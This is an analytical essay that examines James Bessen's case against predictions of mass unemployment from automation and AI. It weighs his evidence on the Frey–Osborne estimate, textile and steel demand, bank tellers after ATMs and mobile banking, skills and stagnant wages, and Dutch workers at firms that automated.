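# James Bessen's case against predictions of mass unemployment from automation and AI

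## Why a job that computers could do is not yet a job lost

James Bessen is an economist at Boston University who studies how new technology changes jobs, skills and wages. He disputes the common forecast that computers, robots and artificial intelligence will cause technological unemployment, meaning lasting unemployment caused by machines doing work people used to be paid for. Bessen (2015) set out his case for general readers in *Toil and Technology*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*. He was then a lecturer at the university's law school, and the article drew on his book of the same year, *Learning by Doing: The Real Connection Between Innovation, Wages, and Wealth*. In 2020 he appeared on *How Automation Expands Opportunities for Human Labor*, a podcast from the think tank ITIF, whose hosts introduced him as executive director of the law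 school's Technology & Policy Research Initiative. He has also made the case in interviews, columns and op-eds, including *The Automation Paradox* in *The Atlantic* in January 2016.

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a task is a single activity, such as dispensing cash. An occupation is partially automated when machines take over some or most of its tasks and people still do the rest, and fully automated when machines do every task and it employs nobody. Bessen also distinguishes replacement, in which machines reduce the total number of jobs, from displacement, in which workers move to other jobs that need new skills. The difference matters for policy because replacement would leave governments coping with ever-growing unemployment, while displacement is mainly a problem of training.

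### The 47 percent estimate

Bessen chose to answer a forecast from Oxford by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne. Their paper, *The Future of Employment* (2013), combined expert opinion with a statistical model to estimate that 47 percent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation.

They started from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes what people in each occupation do, and matched it to 2010 employment figures, which gave them 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose the 70 they felt most confident about, read the task descriptions, and gave each occupation a 1 or a 0. A 1 meant that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of the occupation's tasks, given enough data. In *Behind the headline number*, a critical re-examination, the Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland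 (2019) counted 37 occupations with a 1, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers.

The model then extended these labels to the other 632 occupations. Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET ratings for things they thought machines did badly: handling objects and working in cramped spaces, original and artistic work, and social tasks such as negotiating, persuading and caring for others. From the 70 labelled occupations the model learned how the ratings went with the labels. It gave each occupation a score, *f*, and converted the score into a probability:

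P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores bring it closer to one. The model could account for cases where one rating matters only when another is high. To test the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored about 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But this shows only that the model could reproduce the experts' labels, which may have been wrong. The model's results also sometimes differed from those labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of restaurant servers, whom the experts had labelled as safe but the model gave a probability of 94 percent.

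Finally, Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk. These occupations account for the 47 percent figure; another 19 percent of employment fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent fell below 0.3. The high-risk share depends heavily on the threshold. When Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation, they got 64 percent of jobs with a threshold of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7 and 31 percent with 0.9.

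Frey and Osborne wrote that they "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they considered only the jobs that existed in 2010. They were less careful about dates. They wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but also that readers could take the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the most exposed occupations being automated relatively soon.

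Bessen's summary is close to Frey and Osborne's own wording but a little firmer. He puts 47 percent of employment at high risk of automation "during the next decade or so", which omits their word "unspecified" and shortens the period from a decade or two. He then asks whether nearly half of all jobs are about to disappear, and answers "Not likely". Frey and Osborne had not claimed that they were, although many readers thought they had.

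Osborne and Frey later objected to people reading their study as a prediction. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they insisted that it "wasn't even a prediction" but an estimate of how exposed existing jobs were, though Frey had described it to the New Statesman as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". The 2018 piece was mainly a reply to two lower estimates, 9 percent from researchers in Mannheim and 14 percent from the OECD. Both teams had reused the Oxford labels but applied them to survey data on individual workers, because people with the same job title do different things. Osborne and Frey replied that the Mannheim model counted sex, education and income as inputs, so it rated a taxi driver with a doctorate as less at risk from self-driving cars than one without. They doubted that truck drivers' daily work varies enough to explain the gap between the OECD's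 14 percent and their own 47 percent. They added that firms simplify work to suit a new machine, much as farms with different soils all adopted tractors. Coelli and Borland, who otherwise criticize the Oxford study strongly, partly agree with Osborne and Frey here. They attribute the 9 percent mostly to the survey's coarse occupational groups and limited set of tasks.

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, written a decade after their original paper, Frey and Osborne widened the range of work they thought machines could do to include much online social interaction and some creative work. They also wrote that automating jobs such as copy editing "does not necessarily mean fewer jobs", since cheaper editing might make books cheaper and create work elsewhere in publishing. They and Bessen agree on that point.

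### The reply in "Toil and Technology"

Bessen's argument against reading job losses off such an estimate runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers can do some of the tasks in many jobs.
2. Most of these jobs contain other tasks, which people go on doing.
3. The economy responds when machines make work cheaper. Customers may buy more, the remaining tasks may become more valuable, and new jobs may open in related occupations or in quite different industries.
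4. So the share of work that machines could do does not give the number of jobs that will disappear.

For the third step, Bessen relies mainly on bank tellers, whose jobs survived the spread of cash machines, and on nineteenth-century weavers. One of his smaller examples is automated phone systems, which led to fewer switchboard operators but more receptionists, who took over the part of the work that involved dealing with people.

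Bessen's main disagreement with Frey and Osborne is over the second premise. They gave a 1 only to occupations in which they thought machines could do *every* task, so if they were right about accountants, pointing to accountants' other tasks does not answer them. "Toil and Technology" does not address this. Bessen (2016) does, in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*. He argues that none of the 37 occupations given a 1 had been fully automated so far, so either the labels were wrong or there were serious technical or economic obstacles. Only three years had passed, and full automation might take two decades, but Coelli and Borland found much the same after five years. Employment in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent between 2013 and 2018, against about 10.9 percent in the others. The number of personal care aides, supposedly at high risk, nearly doubled. Once Coelli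 and Borland accounted for how routine an occupation was, the Oxford probabilities did not improve forecasts of its growth.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that a job computers could do will not necessarily disappear. It does not show that job losses will be small, because in a given case customers may not buy more and little work may be left for people. Bessen needs employment records to support the stronger claim that technology has so far displaced workers more than it has replaced them.

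### Sixty years of occupations, and thirty of computers

In the 2015 article he compares job growth from 1982 to 2012 in five broad groups of occupations, ranked by the share of workers who used computers. Scientific and engineering jobs come first, followed by office work, health care, a "low tech" group (which includes food service, education, transport and construction), and manufacturing. More than half of workers in each of the top three groups used a computer in 2001, and all three grew faster than the labour force as a whole. Only manufacturing shrank, losing 5 million jobs over the three decades, but growth elsewhere made up for the loss.

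This evidence is suggestive at best. It covers only five groups, and health care would probably have grown as the population aged, with or without computers. The ranking also measures computer use better than it measures automation. Manufacturing comes last, yet factories are full of labour-saving machines, and Bessen himself writes that improvements in older manufacturing technologies still contribute significantly to job losses.

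Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 US census to 2010, following titles that the census had renamed or merged into broader ones. Many had disappeared, including boardinghouse keepers, because demand for them fell, and telegraph operators, because their technology became obsolete. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation. He concludes that automation over those sixty years was extensive but almost entirely partial. He has since repeated the finding, including in an interview with Charter, a publication about work, where he called the automation of entire jobs "a very unrealistic picture" of technology and of human work.

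An occupation can lose most of its workers and still be listed in the census. Bessen cites telephone operators and typesetters as work that shrank as computers spread, but neither counts as an eliminated occupation. Farming is the extreme case. As Osborne and Frey point out, it employed over 40 percent of the workforce in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. So the census count is good evidence that full automation is rare, but very weak evidence about how many jobs partial automation removes.

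The count also depends on a narrow definition of automation. For Bessen, a machine automates a task when it reduces the human labour needed to perform it. This excludes technology that makes a product obsolete, and airline kiosks that shift the ticket agent's work to the passenger. He excludes such changes because they move work around and need not reduce the total. But the definition leaves out a common way for an occupation to end. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, whose job disappeared once substations controlled electric street lights, even though nobody had built a robot to climb lampposts.

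Bessen's most careful evidence is the 2016 study, which measures growth instead of applying the all-or-nothing test. He followed 317 occupations from 1980 to 2013. He estimated automation by the share of workers in each occupation who told a government survey that they used a computer at work, which averaged 42 percent. He reasons that anyone who does a computerised task has to use the computer. The estimate correlates only loosely, at 0.45, with experts' ratings of how automated each occupation is.

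Occupations that used computers more grew faster. At the average level of use, computer use was associated with about 1.1 percent more employment a year, or 1.7 percent once Bessen allowed for how easily firms could move the work abroad. Both figures are large compared with average growth of 1.2 percent.

One occupation's growth may be another's loss, however. Before desktop publishing, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who composed it and redid it after every round of corrections. With the new software the designer could do all this alone, and employment moved from typesetters to designers. To capture such shifts Bessen estimated an equation of this form:

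growth of an occupation = α × its own computer use + β × computer use across its industry + other factors

Bessen found that an occupation tended to grow when its own workers used computers, and to grow more slowly the more other occupations in its industry used them. The two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a net gain of 0.45 percent a year. In a column for general readers, *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, he described the pattern as "one of humans using machines to replace other humans". The losses fell on the worst-paid quarter of occupations, where few people used computers and the net effect was a decline of 0.43 percent a year.

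The 0.45 percent figure comes from the version of Bessen's equation that allows for offshoring. Without that adjustment, the net effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and when he added controls for industry, his estimates moved back towards that result. It is therefore safer to read the finding as "no sign of a net loss" than as "a small gain". Bessen seems to have grown more cautious too. In a May 2016 draft, he also ruled out computers as a source of job polarization, the tendency of middle-wage jobs to grow more slowly than those above and below them, but by October the claim was no longer in the abstract.

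It is harder to show that computers caused the job growth. Bessen writes that his analysis is "not strictly causal", though he did test the order of events. Computer use in one decade helped to predict job growth, while job growth did not predict later computer use. This makes it less likely that occupations bought more computers because they were growing, but a third factor could still explain both. In his data, 70 percent of workers in the best-paid quarter of occupations used computers, against 17 percent in the worst-paid, and use was also higher where jobs required a degree. Anything else that favoured educated, well-paid work after 1980 would therefore produce part of the same pattern. Comparing occupations also cannot reveal a force that raised or lowered employment in all of them at once.

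Bessen cites two studies that make a stronger case for causation, one by Gaggl and Wright on small British firms and one by Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad on the arrival of broadband in Norway. In the British firms, the technology helped people doing non-routine mental work. It also took over some routine office jobs, but this effect was smaller. The Norwegian results were similar. Both studies concern which workers gain and which lose, so they support his account of jobs shifting between occupations more directly than his claim about the total number of jobs.

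## How automation can increase employment: cloth, bank tellers and demand

Bessen argues that automation can increase employment by making products cheaper. If customers then buy much more of a product, its makers may need more workers than before, even though the machines save labour. Bessen (2019) sets this out in a few lines of algebra in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*.

### When cheaper products mean more jobs

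Employment in an industry, L, equals its output, Q, divided by output per worker, A:

L = Q / A

Bessen assumes that firms compete, so that prices fall in step with the labour needed for each unit. What happens to output then depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If output per worker rises by one percent, the price falls by about one percent and customers buy about ε percent more, but each unit takes one percent less labour. So for each one percent gain in productivity:

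percentage change in employment = ε − 1

Employment grows if the price elasticity of demand is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a shirt, and the price halves too. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 2.83 times as many shirts (2^1.5). Each shirt takes half the labour, so employment rises by about 41 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy only about 1.41 times as many, and employment falls by about 29 percent.

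Much depends on whether prices fall in proportion to the labour saved. They may fall less, because a firm with no competitors can keep the savings as profit and because labour is only part of what a product costs. If wages make up a third of the cost of a shirt and the other costs stay the same, saving one percent of the labour lowers the price by only a third of a percent, and the elasticity of demand has to exceed three before jobs grow. Bessen's 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs* checks the assumption for two industries by comparing output per hour with the ratio of wages to prices. The correlation was 0.98 for cotton textiles and 0.88 for steel, where the costs of energy and materials jumped after 1974. This is good evidence for these two industries, but not much evidence for hospitals or law firms.

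### Power looms

During the nineteenth century, according to Bessen, power looms automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Each yard then took a fiftieth of the labour, so output had to grow more than fifty-fold for weaving jobs to increase. Factory weaving jobs did increase. Bessen reports that output per hour in the American cotton industry as a whole rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If production kept pace with consumption, the industry needed more than three times as many hours of work as before.

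Much of the demand for cloth was still unmet. Bessen writes in *Automation and jobs*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, and that families made much of their cloth at home, slowly. This home production also makes the growth in jobs look larger than it was, because some factory weavers were paid for work that farm households used to do for themselves. Population growth added jobs too, since a larger country would have needed more weavers even if each person had bought no more cloth.

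The new jobs did not necessarily go to the old weavers, either. According to MIT's *What can the early industrial revolution teach us about technology and work*, British cotton factories grew too slowly in the first two decades of the nineteenth century to employ many of the handloom weavers, and Lancashire, where many of them lived, had no other booming industry. In 1820 Britain still had twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers. Bessen's count of factory jobs therefore does not show how the weavers fared, because an industry can gain jobs over a century while many of its original workers lose their livelihoods.

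### Why the jobs later disappeared

Cotton mills kept automating in the twentieth century, and their employment collapsed. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) found that employment rose and then fell in American cotton textiles, steel and car making, and he attributes this pattern to a change in demand. Automation added jobs while demand was highly elastic and removed them once customers had most of what they wanted.

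Bessen's model builds on an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same good differently for different uses. They value cloth for a first set of clothes much more than cloth for curtains. Customers buy cloth for every use that is worth more to them than the price, so each price cut brings in some new uses.

Suppose people have uses for cloth worth anything from nothing to $10 a yard, spread evenly over that range. At $8 a yard, they buy cloth for 20 percent of those uses. A 10 percent price cut, to $7.20, raises this to 28 percent, so sales grow by 40 percent and the elasticity is four. At $2 a yard, they already buy cloth for 80 percent of the uses. Another 10 percent cut, to $1.80, raises this only to 82 percent, so sales grow by 2.5 percent and the elasticity is a quarter. If productivity growth keeps pushing the price down, employment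 rises until the price reaches $5, where the elasticity is one, and falls afterwards. Bessen proves that several common distributions of value, including the normal and the lognormal, also have such a turning point.

He fitted a lognormal version to consumption per person in the three industries and obtained what he calls very rough estimates of the elasticity at each end of his data:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
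|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Between 1950 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from 350,000 to 16,000 in cotton and synthetic textiles and from 550,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen attributes 71 percent of the textile losses and 80 percent of the steel losses to productivity growing faster than demand. Since 1995, this has accounted for only about a third of the textile losses. Most of the later losses came from the collapse of the American clothing industry, the mills' main customer, under foreign competition.

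The model accounts for more than 98 percent of the variation in consumption per person. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can fit almost any series that climbs smoothly and levels off, and Bessen already knew how employment in these industries had turned out. The model also treats cheaper cloth and higher wages as equivalent, because both let an hour's work buy more cloth, so the elasticities partly reflect customers becoming richer. Bessen thinks prices mattered more for cotton, because output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold between 1810 and 2011, while American income per person rose thirtyfold.

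Bessen's best evidence against the usual view, that fast automation by itself destroys jobs, comes from textiles and steel. Productivity in these industries grew about as fast in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, as in the late twentieth, when it was falling. He argues that demand determines whether jobs grow or shrink, and productivity determines how quickly.

Bessen also tested the idea on computers. They should do more harm to employment in manufacturing, because demand for manufactured goods should by now be less elastic than demand for most services. In data on 227 industries from 1984 to 2007, average computer use was associated with a loss of about 3 percent of jobs a year in manufacturing and a gain of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. When he controlled for fixed differences between industries, the gap remained, but both effects were negative. The test therefore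 gives stronger support to his claim that manufacturing is different than to the claim that computers add jobs in services.

In the chapter on AI, Bessen applies the same reasoning to the next ten or twenty years. Where AI serves large unmet needs and leaves people some of the work, it should increase employment, and faster progress should increase it faster. Where customers already have most of what they want, jobs will disappear from the industry, though not necessarily from the economy. He expects elasticities to change slowly, so if AI is used in the same services that computers have been automating for decades, demand should respond about as it did before, "perhaps with a modest decline". For example, the number of paralegals grew while software that searches legal documents for evidence was spreading.

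Bessen does not estimate the elasticity of demand for law, finance or health care in the chapter, and he calls demand's response to AI an empirical question. He presented the chapter at a conference in 2017 and limits his argument to the following 10 to 20 years, a period ending between 2027 and 2037. After that, these markets may be saturated too, and AI may be able to do every task in many more occupations, in which case extra demand would create no work for people.

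### Cash machines and bank tellers

The bank teller is Bessen's best-known example. According to the blog Conversable Economist, the first American cash machine, or ATM, opened on Long Island in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 of them by 1990 and 400,000 by the time Bessen wrote. ATMs took over two of tellers' most common tasks, dispensing cash and accepting deposits. In a 2011 interview, President Obama mentioned them as an example of businesses learning to manage with fewer workers. But the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, an overview from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

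Bessen gives two reasons. First, ATMs made branches cheaper to run, because the average urban branch needed fewer tellers, 13 in 2004 compared with 20 in 1988. Banks competing for customers therefore opened more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43 percent. Second, the tasks left to tellers became more valuable. Banks wanted tellers to get to know customers, especially small businesses, and sell them profitable services, so dealing with people became a more important part of the job than before and handling cash a less important one.

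But these numbers imply that urban branches employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. Tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13, or to 65 percent, while branches grew 43 percent, and 0.65 × 1.43 is about 0.93. Keeping the number of tellers level would have taken 54 percent more branches. Even if cheaper staffing caused all of the growth in branches, the implied elasticity is only about 0.83, below the value of 1 needed to keep employment from falling.

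Bessen does not explain the gap in his article. The figures of 20 and 13 may not refer to tellers at all. In *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hannan and Hanweck (2008) give the same two numbers for the same years, also for the average urban market, but they count every employee of a commercial bank branch. If Bessen took his figures from them, the number of tellers could have held up because tellers may have become a larger share of a smaller staff. Rural branches do not explain the gap, because their staff fell just as sharply, from 22 to 14.

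The teller and branch figures also cover different periods. The doubling of teller jobs is measured from 1970, about 25 years before what Bessen describes as the rapid spread of ATMs, and some of the increase came after 2004, when his branch figures end. The branch figures can therefore explain why teller jobs did not fall by a third, but not why the total rose.

It is also doubtful how much of the branch growth was due to ATMs. Conversable Economist points out that many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s. The New York Fed credits part of the later growth to two federal laws. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 let banks open branches across state lines, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 let them offer insurance and securities that branches could sell. The second law may also help explain the shift towards selling.

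Hannan and Hanweck found more branches where state restrictions were looser and incomes higher. They also found that much of the apparent growth in branches came from one kind of bank replacing another. Commercial banks had 39 percent more branches in 2006 than in 1988, but with savings associations included the increase was only 12 percent, less than population growth. One result does favour Bessen's argument, which is that staff per branch fell most where branch numbers grew fastest. Cheaper branches could explain that pattern, but so could the small counters banks were opening in supermarkets.

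### The decline since 2010

In March 2026 the writer David Oks revived the argument with an essay titled *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*. It opens with Vice President J. D. Vance telling an interviewer that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. Oks accepts that tellers survived the ATM, but blames mobile banking for the later fall in the number of full-time tellers, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022.

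Those figures match the official series, FRED's *Employed full time*, which also shows a partial recovery to 183,000 in 2025. But the series excludes the many part-time tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published survey counts of all tellers in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, and in the editions for May 2004 and May 2007. Its later employment projections give figures for 2010 and, in *Tellers*, for 2025.

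| Year | All tellers | Full-time tellers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 526,750 | 279,000 |
| 2004 | 552,860 | 301,000 |
| 2007 | 607,960 | 342,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | 183,000 |

On the wider count, teller employment fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall another 13 percent by 2035, to 294,500, about the same as in 1970. The decline had begun before Bessen's article appeared in March 2015, but he does not mention it there. The number of full-time tellers was already down to 284,000 in 2014.

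The Bureau agrees with Oks that the main cause is people depositing cheques by phone, which means they visit branches less and banks close branches. According to the Richmond Fed, the United States had more than 90,000 branches at the peak in 2010 and has since lost roughly 20,000, a little over a fifth, so the remaining branches must also have fewer tellers each. The phone is probably not the only cause, though. Teller numbers peaked in 2007, the year the iPhone went on sale, which was too early for it to have had much effect, and the financial crisis followed.

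Tellers' shift to selling and advice did not protect the job either, and it may have been smaller than Bessen suggested. The Bureau still describes tellers as processing routine transactions. They may recommend a product, but they refer interested customers to someone else.

None of this refutes Bessen's general claim about automation. He told Knowable Magazine that the argument was not that automation always increases jobs, "but that it can and often does". The teller case still supports the claim that it can, though less firmly than the usual account implies. He needs other evidence that it often does, and the studies he cites in the VoxEU column are mixed: one found that firms adopting robots increased employment, two found that robots had no effect on it, and one found that they reduced it.

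Teller employment has risen and fallen much as Bessen's model predicts, but the fall had a different cause. In the model, jobs disappear because further price cuts no longer attract many new purchases. Tellers lost work because customers found a substitute for the branch, and the model assumes that no such substitute appears or that its price hardly changes. Telegraph operators are a closer parallel. Bessen does not count this kind of obsolescence as automation, but a forecast of teller employment has to allow for it.

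The model is also hard to use for forecasting, because the turning point can be seen only after demand has slowed. In its projections for 2010 to 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics named online banking and slower branch growth as threats to teller jobs but still expected the number of tellers to grow by 1 percent. The number of full-time tellers fell by about a third over that decade.

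## Skills, stagnant wages and the cost of changing jobs

Bessen thinks new technology does most of its harm by forcing workers in shrinking occupations to find other work. The new jobs need skills that are hard to learn and, for a long time, hard to sell to another employer. He uses this to explain why ordinary workers' pay has stagnated while managers complain that they cannot find the people they need.

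### Why new skills may pay badly at first

Bessen argues that people learn to use a new technology mainly on the job, because schools take years to catch up. At first the technology is often not standardised, so what a worker learns at one firm is of little use to others. Those firms have no reason to bid for the worker, and pay does not rise with skill. Workers therefore see little point in learning at their own expense, and firms hesitate to train them because people leave and the technology soon changes. Once firms settle on common methods, experienced workers become useful to many employers, who compete for them, and pay rises.

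The weakest step in this argument is the claim that firms hold back on training because their methods are no use elsewhere. If that were so, rivals would have little reason to poach the people a firm trains, and the firm should be more willing to train them. The better reason for firms to hold back is that the skills may soon be obsolete.

Bessen takes his historical example from the Industrial Revolution, when, he writes, factory wages stagnated for decades and then rose sharply once technical skills and training had become standardised. Some of the skills weavers still needed after the power loom, such as tending several looms at once, became more valuable. In the late nineteenth century, weavers' wages rose sharply compared with those of other workers. But Bessen gives no wage figures in the article, and that pay rose after standardisation does not prove that standardisation raised it.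 Factories were hiring more weavers over the century, which could also have raised pay.

His modern example is graphic design. In the 1980s, Bessen developed desktop publishing software that showed a page on screen much as it would look in print, according to *Automation Doesn't Mean Automatic Unemployment*, a 2020 interview from Boston University School of Law. As such software moved work from typesetters to designers, he recalls, many typesetters learned enough computer skills to become designers.

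Designers then had to keep learning. The internet created demand for web designers, smartphones created demand for mobile designers, and standards kept changing. Most graphic arts schools went on teaching mainly print. Bessen writes that the median designer still works mainly in print, and that designers' median wage has stagnated for 30 years. The top tenth earn six-figure salaries or high hourly rates as freelancers. These designers taught themselves the new methods and built reputations that show employers what they can do.

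The high pay of the best web designers also complicates the theory, because it implies that many employers already value their skills. The median designer's difficulty is then more in learning those skills on their own, or proving them to an employer, than in a lack of demand.

### The dispute over a skills shortage

Bessen cites a survey of 38,000 managers worldwide by the staffing company ManpowerGroup, in which 35 percent reported trouble hiring people with the skills they needed. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, doubts that such complaints are evidence of a shortage, since there are more educated workers than today's jobs require. Bessen replies that the missing skills are often technical ones that people learn at work, so a country can have plenty of graduates and still lack these skills.

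Cappelli and Bessen disagree less than this exchange suggests. Cappelli (2017), in *The Skills Gap Is a Myth*, accepts that most employers struggle to find qualified people, and says employers should provide more training on the job. Bessen also wants more learning at work, but he thinks individual firms have good reasons not to pay for it. Part of the disagreement is over the term "skills gap", which the US Congressional Research Service notes people use for several different conditions.

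Gary Burtless, an economist at the Brookings Institution, makes a stronger objection. If skilled workers were scarce, employers would raise their wages. The median wage has not been rising, so Burtless concludes that there is no shortage. He says managers who cannot fill a vacancy should give applicants "a compelling reason to take the job".

Bessen agrees that employers will bid up the pay of people with scarce skills, but he denies that the median worker has them. If new technology is hard to learn, a minority will master it and earn more, while everyone else's skills lose value and their pay stagnates or falls. A skills shortage would then produce a flat median wage.

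To support this, he compares wage growth within broad groups of occupations at the median and at the 90th percentile, the wage that only a tenth of workers exceed. In office work and health care, which both use computers heavily, pay grew much faster at the 90th percentile than at the median. In computer-intensive occupations, pay also rose faster for experienced workers than for new hires, and faster for college graduates than for people who had only finished high school. Bessen does not say that pay grew faster at the 90th percentile in scientific and engineering jobs, which he ranks highest in computer use.

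Bessen's reply defeats Burtless's argument as stated, because the median wage cannot show whether a skill that few people have is scarce. But his own evidence does not establish a shortage either, because he infers from high pay that the top tenth have valuable technical skills, without measuring those skills. A manager's rising salary would widen the pay gap just as much as a programmer's. A better test would be to compare the pay of people in the same occupation with and without a particular skill, and see whether the difference shrinks as more people learn it.

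The employer surveys cannot settle the matter. In a Harvard Business Review article, Bessen dismissed the idea that thousands of managers were conspiring to mislead the public. Downes calls that remark naive in *Employers Aren't Just Whining*, a blog post about the article. But no conspiracy is necessary, because a manager can honestly report trouble hiring at the wage on offer. Employers also raised their requirements during the last recession, when they could be choosy, and relaxed them as applicants became scarcer, according to a study described by CIO Dive, a trade news site.

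### Bargaining power as a rival explanation

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that works with trade unions, blames stagnant pay on employers' power over wages. American productivity rose by more than 90 percent between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by 33 percent, according to institute figures reported in *US workers’ share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026). In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) attribute the slow growth in pay to weaker unions, a minimum wage that governments allowed to erode, and policies that left unemployment too high for long periods.

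They also attack the reasoning behind technological explanations. Economists can observe the pay and numbers of graduates and other workers. If they assume that employers compete for labour and have no power to set wages, they can infer from these figures that demand for graduates has risen, and then credit computers with the change. If employers do have that power, pay can diverge without any such change in demand. This criticism also applies to Bessen, who infers from the pay of the top tenth that their skills are in demand. Bivens and Zipperer start from nearly the same fact, that only the top tenth of American earners have had raises close to productivity growth since the late 1970s, but reach a different conclusion.

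Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity growth had picked up sharply, yet most workers got healthy raises. They credit those raises to low unemployment. This is awkward for Bessen's account, because ordinary pay rose without a long wait for training to catch up. But a weak minimum wage does not obviously explain why pay would become more unequal among office workers in particular.

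The explanations may also overlap. A worker whose skills are worthless elsewhere cannot credibly threaten to leave, which gives the employer power over their pay. The unstandardised skills Bessen describes would then be one source of the imbalance that the institute complains about.

The Economic Policy Institute (2026) has applied the same view to AI. In a May 2026 webinar, it described its level of alarm as "pretty low", arguing that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who benefits. Its November brief, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, recommends stronger bargaining rights, including through a bill called the PRO Act, and notes that unions have already negotiated limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement.

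### What happened to Dutch workers

Bessen's later research measures what automation costs the workers it affects. With the economists Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, he followed workers before and after their employers automated. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (2023) found that these workers lost a total of 9 percent of one year's earnings over five years.

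Bessen, Goos and colleagues give the fullest account of the method in a July 2020 draft. They linked government records on individual workers to a survey of 35,567 private firms outside finance, which employed about 5 million people a year between 2000 and 2016. Firms reported what they paid outside specialists for automation services. These services include self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service as well as factory equipment, but the data do not identify the technology or count automation work that firms did themselves.

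Most firms spent little on automation, on average 0.44 percent of their other costs, but some occasionally spent far more. The researchers counted a year as a spike if a firm's automation spending, adjusted for inflation, was at least three times its average in other years. They treated the year of the largest spike as the year the firm automated. About 29 percent of firms had at least one spike.

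Firms that never had a spike would make a poor comparison, because firms that automated were already on a different path. Their employment grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. The researchers therefore compared workers at firms that automated in a given year with workers at firms that did so at least five years later. For example, they compared people whose employer automated in 2003 with people whose employer automated in 2008 or afterwards. Everyone had worked at their firm for at least three years, and the researchers matched the two groups by industry, year and previous pay. The estimated effect is then:

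effect = change in pay at firms that automated − change in pay at firms that automated later

This design assumes that pay in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it did in the years before automation. The result held when the researchers excluded firms that had been through takeovers or restructuring. It was somewhat smaller when they excluded firms that appeared to have new managers, who may have made other changes.

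Workers' losses grew from about 1 percent of their previous annual pay in the year of automation to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 percent in the following years. These losses add up to 10 percent in the draft, or about 4,000 euros. The estimate was 8 percent in the 2019 draft *Automatic Reaction*, 11 percent in a summary for policymakers, and 9 percent in the published article.

People also left gradually. In the fifth year, 12.5 percent of those still at a firm that had automated left it, against 8.8 percent in the comparison group. In *Automation*, a summary for policymakers, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2020) put the extra departures at about 2 percent of established workers in the first year and just under 13 percent over five years. The data do not show who resigned and who lost their job. Economists who study mass layoffs usually look at firms that dismiss at least 30 percent of their workforce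 at once, and find lasting cuts in pay. But the Dutch study found no clear fall in daily wages.

Bessen and his co-authors attribute the lost income mainly to extra time out of work, about 13 days over five years beyond the comparison group's 82. But 13 days is about 5 percent of a working year, so it explains at most half of a 10 percent loss. Cuts in daily pay too small for the study to detect reliably may explain some of the rest.

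The losses may also have been much more uneven than the average suggests, because most workers stayed where they were. If the whole 11 percent loss in the policymakers' summary had fallen on the 13 percent who left because of automation, each of them would have lost about ten months' pay. The true figure is probably lower, since some who stayed may have lost income too, but the average of a few weeks' pay still poorly describes what happened to those who left.

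In the July 2020 draft, workers received about 600 euros more in benefits over five years, nearly all of it unemployment insurance, which offset 15 percent of what they had lost. After five years, automation had also raised the share of workers in early retirement by 0.3 percentage points, from a base of 1.7 percent.

The published study found the largest losses among older and middle-educated workers and at smaller firms. The evidence on age is more consistent than the evidence on skill. The policymakers' summary reported no significant difference between high and low earners, while the later draft found somewhat larger losses among people poorly paid for their age. *Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups* mentions another study of the Netherlands in which the least educated workers suffered. People who joined their firm less than three years before it automated lost nothing on average, perhaps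 because they adapted more easily or because firms had hired them with the new technology in mind.

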